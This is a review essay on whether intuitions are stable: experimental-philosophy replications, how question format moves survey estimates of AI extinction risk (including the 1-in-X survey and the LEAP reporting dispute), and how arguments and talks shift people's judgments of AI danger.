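The second replication is harder to interpret. Reading about Dave's coin first raised the share of "yes" answers by 18 percentage points, a large and statistically strong effect that agrees with Wright's. Other people in the experiment first read about Suzy, who looks at the only real barn in an area full of fake ones. In Wright's study, only 26% of the people who first read a barn story said that Charles knows, the lowest figure of all, but in the replication 52% did, well above the figure for people who read nothing first. Ziółkowski and his colleagues think their positive results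 here are probably flukes. They concede that order could still matter for one wording combined with one answer format, though such a narrow effect would be a weak basis for general conclusions about philosophy.

The table also shows a difference that nobody set out to test. When people read no other case first, 39% credited Charles with knowledge if a rock had rewired his brain, and 61% did if a surgeon had implanted a thermometer. The comparison is rough because the two groups took part in separate experiments, but the difference is larger than any order effect in the three replications. It may be reasonable, if people think it matters that someone designed the device to be accurate.

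### The case for stability

In the largest check on experimental philosophy as a whole, a team led by Florian Cova repeated 40 studies and confirmed the results of about three quarters of them. A similar project in psychology had confirmed fewer than half of 100 studies.

Knobe thinks the remaining failures follow a pattern. In most experimental-philosophy studies, researchers vary the text that participants read, and he reports that 90% of these studies in Cova's project replicated. In a smaller number, all participants answer the same question and researchers vary the situation, such as the smell of the room or what participants have just been doing. He says that almost none of the situation studies that anyone has tried to replicate have replicated.

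His main example is experiments on disgust, which restrictionists had cited as evidence that moral intuitions are unstable. In one, people who washed their hands after watching a revolting film scene made milder moral judgments. The effect was large, at 0.85 standard deviations, but a replication found an effect of only 0.01. In another, 57 people drank something sweet, neutral or bitter, and the bitter drink appeared to make moral judgments much harsher. A replication with 1,137 people found a negligible effect in the opposite direction. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled 51 studies of disgust, with 5,102 participants in total, and found a small average effect that disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

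Attempts to make people think harder have had similarly little effect. An early experiment suggested that solving trick puzzles first made people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, but Cova's team repeated it with 729 people and found no significant change. Markus Kneer and colleagues tried four ways of encouraging reflection, including a forced delay and a payment, on four philosophical cases, and none changed people's intuitions. This is evidence against the suggestion that unreliable intuitions are just hasty and that a moment's thought would fix them.

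Intuitions are also similar across many demographic groups. Toni Adleberg and colleagues tested fourteen cases in which philosophers had suspected a difference between men and women, and found a difference in one. Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues described a deterministic world to people in many countries and asked whether anyone in it could have free will. About 47% said yes and 53% said no, with no significant difference between regions of the world.

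The last result shows that intuitions can be stable without being accurate. Whichever answer is right, about half the participants were wrong, and the proportion was similar everywhere. Knobe says explicitly that he is defending the claim that intuitions are stable, not that they are usually true. He also admits that he cannot explain the stability, and that he would have wrongly predicted a large effect in every experiment he reviews.

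Personality and thinking style are exceptions. A common test of reflectiveness uses puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The tempting answer is ten cents, but the correct one is five. In Hannikainen's data, 42% of people with the lowest score said that free will is impossible in a deterministic world, compared with 63% of those with the highest. More reflective people are also more likely to deny knowledge in Gettier cases. Machery and Stich cite correlations like these against Knobe. He accepts that they are real but thinks they may help to settle philosophical questions, because the answers that careful thinkers favour may deserve more trust. That seems plausible for puzzles with a known answer, but it is much less clear that it applies to free will,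 because nobody can independently check who is right.

### Framing effects as conflicting intuitions

Knobe calls people's intuitions unstable only when they answer exactly the same question differently. If their answers differ when researchers change the wording, he calls their intuitions inconsistent. By this definition, his early finding with Nichols about responsibility in a deterministic world is an inconsistency, because one group answered a question about a particular man and the other answered a question about people in general.

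Knobe (2025) develops the idea in a blog post, *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*. Priming is the supposed influence of incidental things, such as a dirty desk or a picture of money, on what people do or judge next. Psychologists used to treat both priming and framing as signs that almost anything can influence people. Framing effects have since replicated, but many famous priming effects have not, so Knobe concludes that framing needs a different explanation.

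His example is a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens 600 people. One group of participants chooses between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone. The other group chooses between letting 400 people die for certain and a one-third chance that nobody dies. Both groups have the same options, but people tend to choose certainty in the first version and the gamble in the second.

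On the traditional view, the wording pushes an unstable judgment one way or the other. Knobe suggests that people instead have three stable intuitions:

1. In the first version, the certain option is right.
2. In the second version, the gamble is right.
3. The right choice cannot differ between the two versions.

These cannot all be true, but a person can have all of them at once, and Knobe says he does. Knowing that at least one must be wrong does not remove the conflict, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after you measure them. Many old philosophical problems have the same structure. For example, a driver who kills a child seems to deserve more blame than an equally careless driver who gets home safely, yet it also seems that luck cannot change how much blame someone deserves.

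This is still a hypothesis, supported mainly by the failure of the rival picture and by evidence that the same framing effects appear in many cultures. Knobe describes a way to test it in a reply to a reader. If he is right, people should be able to feel the pull of both descriptions at once, whereas on the older view each description temporarily puts them into a way of thinking that hides the other. Experiments in which each participant reads only one version cannot distinguish these possibilities. The hypothesis also does not cover order effects in which the wording of the target case stays the same.

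The new label makes less difference to the restrictionist challenge than it may seem to. Whether "400 will die" reveals a second intuition or disturbs the first, the wording has no bearing on which option is better, and someone who has seen only one version has no warning that the other would have led them to a different answer. The hypothesis does suggest an easy remedy, which is to rewrite a question in several equivalent ways and see whether one's answer changes. People whose answers change have found the problem without running an experiment, but they still have to work out which intuition to give up.

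### Moral judgments

The best-supported order effects come from trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the sidetrack case, someone can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a person off a bridge into its path. Several teams have found that people are more likely to say diverting the trolley is wrong if they have just read the footbridge case.

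The influence runs mostly in one direction. Reading the sidetrack case first has little or no effect on judgments about the footbridge case. Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann attribute this to what people pay attention to. In the sidetrack case, readers normally concentrate on the five who will live. The footbridge case forces them to think about the person who will die, and they then think about the person on the sidetrack in the same way. Wiegmann and Waldmann predicted no effect in a case where someone pushes three people out of the trolley's way but thereby causes another person's death, because the rescue and the death are hard to think about separately. They found none. Knobe concludes that the order effect is real but narrow.

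The effect extends at least a little beyond the sidetrack case. Andow (2017), in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, describes a similar effect for a track that loops back towards the five people. More people approve of diverting the trolley onto the loop after reading the sidetrack case than after reading one in which the bystander's body has to stop the trolley.

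If Wiegmann and Waldmann are right about the mechanism, this kind of variation is less clearly a defect. The death of the person on the sidetrack clearly matters to whether diverting the trolley is permissible, and a reader who had ignored it may judge better after another case has drawn attention to it. The footbridge case may instead make readers give that death too much weight, and the experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

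Philip Stratton-Lake suggested that intuitions about what *counts* for or against an act may not shift with framing, even if verdicts about what is permissible do. For example, presumably everyone agrees that killing a bystander counts against pushing a button, whatever they conclude overall. Andow tested this suggestion with four kinds of framing: the two trolley order effects, the disease problem, and a change in who acts, from "you" to a third person. He found these intuitions stable enough to shift the burden of proof onto their critics, but not stable enough for a confident defence of them.

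Changing "you" to a third person made no detectable difference in either the first experiment, with 199 people, or the second, with 204. But about a quarter of the people in the first experiment did not agree that causing a bystander's death counts against an act. Judgments about the benefits also varied with the case. When someone else was acting, 90% agreed that saving five lives counts in favour of diverting the trolley, but only 69% agreed that it counts in favour of pressing a button that moves a bystander into the trolley's path. Both acts save five lives, so it is hard to see why that should count in favour of one and not the other. Andow allows that some participants may have misunderstood the question and given their overall verdict on the act.

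In the second experiment, each person judged both the sidetrack and the footbridge case. The inconsistency rate was 20% for the claim that saving five counts in favour and 17% for the claim that killing one counts against, so roughly four people in five gave the same answer in both cases. This bears on Demaree-Cotton's doubt about the size of framing effects on moral judgments, although here the case itself changed and not just its description. If the right answer is the same in both cases, an inconsistency rate of 20% means the average error rate must be at least 10%. The rate may be much higher, since people can also be consistently wrong.

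### What the surviving results can support

Three of the effects that restrictionists relied on most in the 2000s are no longer good evidence for a general challenge to intuition: the cultural difference over Gettier cases, the influence of disgust, and the Truetemp order effect. This matters most for Machery's argument that most untested cases are probably unreliable because most tested ones are. The tested cases now look considerably more stable than they did when he wrote. He can still appeal to the order effects in moral cases. He can also argue that several small influences may add up, but he needs evidence that they do.

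He can also reach a similar conclusion from ordinary disagreement. When people divide almost evenly over free will or the reference of "Gödel", a large share of them must be wrong if the question has a single right answer, even if no irrelevant factor influenced their judgments. This argument is simpler than the original and rests on better data, but it covers only the cases on which people are divided. It gives no reason to distrust the widely shared judgment that Smith, in Gettier's story about the ten coins, has a true belief but not knowledge. It also concerns untrained participants, so philosophers can still reply that their own intuitions are better.

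The surviving evidence best fits the more modest position of Weinberg and Alexander, who ask what experiments can add to armchair reflection. The failed replications are part of the answer. Experimental philosophers who had spent years on the subject expected disgust and order to matter a great deal, and Knobe expected most of his own field's results to come out differently. If experts cannot tell by reflection alone which factors influence intuitions, someone has to test them, and the tests will sometimes vindicate an intuition that looked suspect.

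None of these experiments concerned AI, and in most of them participants judged cases instead of making predictions. Still, the results give little reason to worry that someone's view of AI extinction depends on the state of their desk. They suggest checking first whether it depends on how the question describes the risk and on the form in which the person has to answer.

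## How the form of the question changes estimates of AI extinction

People can put the chance of human extinction from AI at 2% or at 1 in 30 million, depending on how a researcher asks. The evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity in 2022 and introduced the results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The institute also put some of the tournament's questions to 912 college graduates.

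### The 1-in-X survey

The graduates first answered in percentages. Their median estimate was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then went back to them and asked them to fill in the *X* in "1 in *X*". This time they also saw ten reference probabilities, known chances of familiar events, including these three:

- 1 in 2: a fair coin lands tails
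- 1 in 300,000: a person dies from lightning at some point in their life
- 1 in 10 million: a random newborn becomes US president

The median estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, and from 2% to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The new estimates are smaller by factors of 750,000 and 600,000, respectively.

A gap this large would change almost any practical decision. With about 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of killing everyone means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270.

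Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the survey with Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The graduates' first answers had fallen between those of the tournament's two groups, and Karger thought their second answers should make people hesitate to trust either group's numbers. As of September 2024, the institute had not yet tried the new format on either group.

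The reference probabilities may have pulled the answers down, because someone who has just read a list of tiny chances may take it as a hint about how small an answer to give. Karger's team checked this by removing the lowest probability from the list, and several people then chose the lowest number that remained. Karger suggested that these people may either be very bad at judging small chances or just want to say that the risk is very low. He was not sure how to treat their answers.

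The percentage format may have raised answers in a similar way. People mostly use percentages for moderate chances, such as the chance of rain, and they like whole numbers. The smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%, which is 300,000 times as large as 1 in 30 million.

The institute changed two things at once, the format and the examples, so half of the relevant comparison is missing:

| | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in *X*" |
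|---|---|---|
| Without reference probabilities | 2% | unknown |
| With reference probabilities | unknown | 1 in 30 million |

Researchers could easily test the other two combinations of answer format and examples. They could tell one group that the lifetime chance of dying from lightning is about 0.0003% and ask for a percentage, and ask another group for a "1 in *X*" answer with no examples. If the first group still said about 2%, the examples alone would not explain the drop, and if the second group did, the format alone would not explain it.

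The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. The graduates gave their percentages first, and people who are asked a question again may suspect that their first answer was wrong. Randomly assigning each person to only one version of the question would avoid this.

The ratio of 600,000 compares two medians, so a typical person's answer may not have changed by that much. At least half of the graduates must have said 2% or less the first time. If all of those people moved to 1 in 30 million or below, the median would fall just as far even if everyone else gave the same answer twice.

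The list of rare events might have helped people use small numbers properly, or it might have led them to pick a number from the range in front of them. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, so both sets of answers are in doubt.

### Format effects among AI researchers

AI researchers have more practice with numbers than most people, but the format of a question affects their answers too. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). AI has since advanced much faster than most of the answers implied, so the forecast dates are outdated. The comparisons between formats are still useful because the survey assigned question versions at random.

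Grace and colleagues asked in two ways when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of this to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half how likely it was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The fixed-years version had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. The researchers did not know which version was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

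The other comparison produced a much larger gap. Some respondents estimated when machines could take over all *tasks*, and others when machines could take over all *occupations*. The table gives the year by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

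A job seems to consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the date given for jobs should not be later than the date given for tasks. But the questions differed in their assumptions and context as well as their wording. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, people had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about a surgeon's work may have made full automation seem further away, which would be an order effect. Some people may also have thought the occupation question was about when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions to the contrary.

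Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give a third estimate in the 2025 journal version of their paper. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, and extrapolated from the answers. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the task question and far from the 93 years from the occupation question, though it applies to single areas and ignores any acceleration. AI Impacts' reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combines the task and occupation answers instead of showing only one. Averaging them is a sensible compromise as long as nobody knows which question produces misleading answers, but it does not resolve the conflict between them.

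Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Everyone also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence by dividing 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

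| What people estimated in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, one of five options | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The answers in the first two rows are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than AI-caused extinction in general. Yet people gave higher answers to the narrower question. Given the number of people and the spread of their answers, a gap this large between the means would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The 2022 means showed the same pattern, at 20.5% for the narrower question and 15.7% for the broader one. Perhaps mentioning loss of control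 gives people a concrete way to imagine the disaster.

The last row has the lowest mean of the four, even though two features of its question should push the answer up. An "extremely bad" outcome includes extinction and perhaps other disasters, and respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes probably leaves less for each.

These effects are modest, with the highest median twice the lowest and the highest mean a little more than twice the lowest. But every version asked for a percentage, so the similarity of the answers is no evidence that switching to "1 in *X*" would have little effect on researchers' estimates. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on the college graduates might apply to AI researchers "at some scale", though expertise and quantitative training might reduce it.

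A newer study gives more reason to trust forecasts of dates. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 when AI would have experiences of its own. They too used fixed-date and fixed-probability versions of the question. After fitting a curve to each person's answers, they found no significant difference between the versions.

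The raw answers agree less well for distant dates. The researchers' median chance for 2100 was 70% in the fixed-date version, but in the fixed-probability version their median year for reaching 90% was 2100. Dreksler and colleagues point out that people could not answer "never" in the fixed-probability version, which may have made those forecasts too early. Someone who doubts that AI will ever have experiences can give a low percentage for 2100, but has no good answer when asked for the year in which the chance reaches 90%.

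Grace also ran the AI Impacts survey again in 2024. In October 2025, Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, still described the results as "coming soon".

### Questions that take the danger for granted

Random assignment can reveal the effect of a difference between questions, but not the effect of something they all share. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected to a shared feature of the questions in an AI Impacts survey. He was one of about 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited, but he declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In particular, some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will eventually exist, which not every AI researcher believes.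 Dietterich thought that almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it, objecting that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen.

Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. That is a good reason to ask about extinction, but the questions may still inflate the answers.

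The evidence mildly favours the survey on Dietterich's specific point. The question that assumed high-level machine intelligence had the lowest mean of the four, and respondents could also use it to predict an extremely good outcome. The three direct questions about extinction did not assume such machines, so anyone who thought them impossible could answer 0%. Van Erven is right that most of the questions specify no mechanism, but specifying one might not lower the estimates, since the only question that named a cause, the loss of human control, produced the highest estimates.

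All four questions mention extinction, and the mention alone may make it seem like a serious possibility. This more general worry is harder to dismiss, though Grace answers part of it in the FAQ. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. About 95% of the people who began the survey finished it, so few can have left in protest at the later questions. This doesn't rule out an effect of mentioning extinction. A better test would be to ask people to list the most likely long-run outcomes in their own words before mentioning extinction to them.

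Grace also concedes that the answers are ambiguous. The direct questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, and some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. A headline about a "5% chance of extinction" is therefore more specific than the respondents' answers.

Dietterich also objected that most people who answer such surveys do not carry out a careful risk analysis. If he is right, many of their answers are close to intuitions, and the restrictionist challenge applies to them more directly than to the results of explicit models.

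### The dispute over the expert panel

Even when people understand a question, someone can misreport their answers. This happened with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up to track experts' predictions about AI. One of the 18 questions in its 2025 report described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030. The institute summarized the answers by saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. The question was about AI progress, not extinction, but the mistake could occur in any survey of this kind.

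In November 2025 Yarrow Bouchard criticised the question in a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*. Bouchard's first complaint was that even the "slow" scenario was very ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Since there was no slower option, the scenarios might have led people to expect more progress than they otherwise would.

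A member of the report team replied that some people had the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already come true. As of late 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the programming part of the scenario was not too ambitious. But even a realistic scenario could still have swayed people's answers. To test whether it did, the institute would have to give another group a version with a slower option.

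Bouchard's later complaint was more serious. The institute had asked what percentage of the panel's members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. It then reported the predicted share of votes as a probability. But a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that the report had mixed up:

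1. How likely is rapid progress?
2. How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
3. What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The institute asked the third question, described it in a footnote as something like the second, and presented the answers in the main text as if it had asked the first.

A variation on titotal's example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it does not, 20% of the panel to choose it by mistake. The average expected share is then

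0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

That is the best answer if the institute scores forecasts by squared error. If it scores them by absolute error, the best answer is 20%, the more likely of the two shares. Both answers differ from the expert's actual probability of rapid progress, which is 23%.

Probably few panelists made such calculations. The question was three and a half pages long and consisted mostly of descriptions of the scenarios. According to titotal, at least one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading it, and nobody can now tell how each person interpreted it.

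By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The new wording is that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended the design of the question by arguing that it can check a prediction about votes in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about how fast progress has been. It also argued that the report's main findings did not depend on this question, which titotal accepted as fair. But titotal would have asked directly for the probability of each scenario and used the questions about votes as a supplement. That seems right, since readers mostly want to know what the experts believe about AI.

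Bouchard cited the 1-in-X survey as proof that wording can change answers enormously. The dispute adds no further evidence for this, because the institute asked the scenario question in only one way. The member of the report team said that the panel includes tests of framing and that the results will follow.

### Unstable judgments or bad translation

The graduates' answers could have fallen from 2% to 1 in 30 million for either of two reasons. They may have had no settled view about AI extinction, so they formed a new judgment for each version of the question. Or they may have thought all along that AI extinction was very unlikely, without knowing what number to put on it.

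Karger suspects that people who give a low percentage often cannot distinguish it from 1 in 300,000. He gives the example of a podcast interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who wanted to be optimistic about the chance that AI will cause human extinction. The journalist asked whether that meant zero, and in Karger's retelling Khan answered, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." Many forecasters would consider 15% extremely pessimistic.

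The survey offers some support for the translation explanation. People who choose the lowest number on a list, and do so again when the list changes, may have a constant opinion that the numbers fail to capture. The median for AI extinction was also a fairly stable share of the median for extinction from all causes, at two fifths in the percentage format and half in the 1-in-X format. But this is weak evidence, because people who picked tiny numbers almost at random could have produced the same pattern, provided they remembered that extinction from AI cannot be more likely than extinction from all causes.

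Difficulty translating beliefs into percentages cannot explain every high estimate. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans about extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, but the median was around 15%. Many who said 1% may have meant "almost certainly not". This is less plausible for the half who said 15% or more, though Khan's remark suggests it is true of some of them.

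Grace makes a similar argument about AI researchers. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to give a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers gave much higher numbers, and it would be strange if 10% or 50% also meant a minuscule chance. Grace allows that many answers of 0% and 1% may mean tiny fractions of a percent, but these don't affect the median and barely affect the mean. The argument is persuasive for researchers, whose median was 5%, but less so for the graduates. Their median of 2% is close to the lowest whole numbers, and the people who said 2% or less could have caused the entire drop.

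Grace also argues that people who have thought a lot about AI's effects on society must have come across other rare events, yet their estimates of the risk are similar to other people's or somewhat higher. This argument is weaker, because people who already find AI dangerous have more reason to think about it, and someone can know that lightning deaths are rare without comparing them with AI extinction. Grace's stronger point is that, as far as she knew in October 2025, researchers had observed the enormous drop only once.

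Difficulty with small numbers also explains little of the other format effects. A 50% chance is easy to understand, but AI researchers still gave dates 17 years apart when they answered in different formats. The member of the panel's report team similarly treated the 1-in-X result as a problem of measuring low probabilities, separate from framing in general. The dates more plausibly differ because people have no precise forecast until someone asks, and the question affects which one they form.

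Knobe's account of framing suggests how both explanations could be partly right. A 0.1% chance may seem negligible while a 1 in 1,000 chance seems worrying, although they are equal. Someone could have both reactions, keep both after noticing the conflict, and have no single underlying estimate to translate.

A good way to test the translation explanation would be to ask people whether AI extinction by 2100 is more or less likely than each of several familiar events, and to vary the format of the other questions in the survey. If the numerical estimates changed but the rankings stayed the same, the problem would lie mainly in how people turn their judgments into numbers. If the rankings changed too, the judgments themselves would be unstable.

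The institute has instead studied events with known frequencies. Karger gives the example of asking people, in several formats, for the chance that lightning or a falling fridge will kill someone, and comparing their answers with the true figures. Pavel Atanasov is leading a large experiment on forecasts of low and moderate probabilities. As of September 2024 it had covered only a few hundred people, but some formats already seemed to produce more accurate forecasts than others. Such experiments could show which format to prefer for rare events in general. A format that gives inaccurate estimates for lightning deaths would be a poor choice for AI, but the experiments cannot show that any format works for an event with no track record.

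If the judgments are unstable, the restrictionist challenge applies fully to them. Intuitive estimates of 2% and 1 in 30 million are then equally poor evidence of how dangerous or safe AI is.

If the problem is translation, the challenge is narrower. The judgment that AI extinction is very unlikely may be stable, and the survey gives no reason to distrust it, but it is too vague for most of the arguments in which people use it. Suppose the estimates for 2100 applied to the survival-story formula of Cappelen and colleagues, and a sceptic gave each of the four stories the same probability. A 2% chance of doom would require a probability of about 62% for each story, while a chance of 1 in 30 million would require about 98.6%. Many people could honestly call both risks "very unlikely", but only the second estimate requires near-certainty that each story would save humanity if the others failed.

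## How arguments, comparisons and personal background shift judgments of AI danger

A good argument can give people new information about AI, while switching from percentages to "1 in *X*" does not. So when people's judgments change after they hear an argument, the change is a reason to doubt those judgments only if something other than the argument's content caused the change.

### Five hundred people with one argument each

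In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested arguments for AI risk on about 570 Americans and reported the results in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or take away much of its power. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the estimate again.

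In the first of four rounds, a list of counterarguments followed each argument. For example, one argument was that people with much more power might choose futures that others would consider catastrophic. AI Impacts lists the reply that human values might turn out to be fairly similar. Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Those who lowered it often said they had found the argument fairly compelling.

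Grace and Young then removed the counterarguments. In the main round, with 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If each change had been equally likely to go up or down, the numbers raising and lowering their estimates would differ by at least this much about 7% of the time, so the round is weak evidence that the arguments had any overall effect.

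Someone who had assumed that the case for AI danger was strong might have good reason to worry less after seeing it next to several objections. But a commenter on the post found it "embarrassing (as a human)" that counterarguments could reverse the direction of the shift. The commenter also suggested adding a reply to each counterargument. If the estimates then went back up, readers might just be agreeing with whichever side they read last.

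One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. Grace and Young introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, although it ranked third from last at raising their risk estimates. The ratings are therefore a poor measure of the arguments' quality. The changes in estimates may be a slightly better one, since the arguments that Grace and Young considered weakest also did roughly worst at raising them.

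The argument from expert opinion did worst. Participants were told that experts put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%. The median starting estimate in the poll was 11% and the mean was 24%, so the experts' figure gave most participants a reason to lower their estimates, and those who did so may still have learned something from the argument.

Other changes look more like noise. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. People who answered with a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. Starting estimates were also substantially lower when people chose from buttons labelled with ranges. Young suspects that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

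Grace and Young call the poll "small and scrappy" and say they did no careful analysis or error checking. Responses with and without counterarguments also came from different rounds, whose participants may have differed in other ways.

### An audience at Harvard

A longer and more forceful presentation had a clearer effect. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a roughly 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments and drawing out his case, and the audience asked questions at the end.

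Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the typical change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

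The size of the shift depended on how much people already knew about the topic, by their own account.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before Soares spoke, estimates did not differ significantly by familiarity with the arguments. Afterwards, newcomers gave higher estimates than people who already knew the arguments, who had changed their minds less. Learning could explain why the newcomers changed more, since they had more to learn. But if they had simply caught up with everyone else, their estimates should have ended near the others', not above them.

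People who know the topic may also have met objections that did not come up in an hour at Harvard, or some of the newcomers' alarm may have worn off by the weekend. The groups are too small to test either explanation, and the "expert" row depends on two people who changed their answers.

Kestin and Soares think the changes were genuine updates, partly because people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. But a charismatic speaker with a bad argument could also raise both estimates and confidence. They acknowledge that the audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and that some people may have felt pressure to report more worry afterwards. The study also had no comparison group that heard a different talk.

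### A test for learning

Neither study can show whether learning or something else explains the shifts in judgment, but a larger experiment could. Researchers would randomly assign people to different texts and look for the patterns below.

| Check | Learning | Noise | Pressure or presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask twice with no text in between | Few answers change | As many change as after an argument | Few answers change |
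| Show an irrelevant text labelled as an argument | No overall shift | Changes in both directions cancel out | Estimates shift towards the label |
| Show an argument and a rebuttal, in either order | Same final estimate | Same average, with wide scatter | The later text has more influence |
| Ask again a month later | Most of the shift remains | Answers scatter again | Most of the shift disappears |

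The first check matters most for the AI Impacts poll. Without knowing how many people would have given a different number anyway, nobody can tell how many of the 35% whose answers changed were influenced by what they read. The last check matters most for the Harvard study. *The Hidden Puppet Master*, a 2026 study of how conversations with AI change beliefs, has the same gap. It measured beliefs only straight after the conversation, so it could not distinguish lasting change from "transient compliance".

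*Just the Facts* (2026) ran a version of the second check on another topic, using an AI system that tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The system was much less effective when told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Roughly halving the length of its replies made no clear difference, so their content probably accounted for most of the effect.

Headlines about AI are a harder case, because they contain a claim but not much support for it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed some participants five headlines, with short lead texts, that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. These participants rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than people who saw no headlines, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in a study of 3,000 people and by 0.25 in a later study of 4,800. The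 news that serious people are worried is some evidence for someone who has never heard of the issue, but another headline should have no effect on someone who already knows about it, because it adds no new information.

The four checks show only that people responded to the content. A shift could pass all of them and still be a mistake, because people can learn falsehoods and remember them for years.

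### Whether a smarter machine seems more moral

People also bring their own expectations to the question. Melanie Mitchell is confident that a superintelligent system would care about human values, perhaps because she expects intelligence and morality to go together. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, tested whether others share this expectation. In a pilot study, 331 British people read that experts expect AI either to surpass human intelligence, perhaps soon, or to stay far below it. They then rated future AI from 1 to 7.

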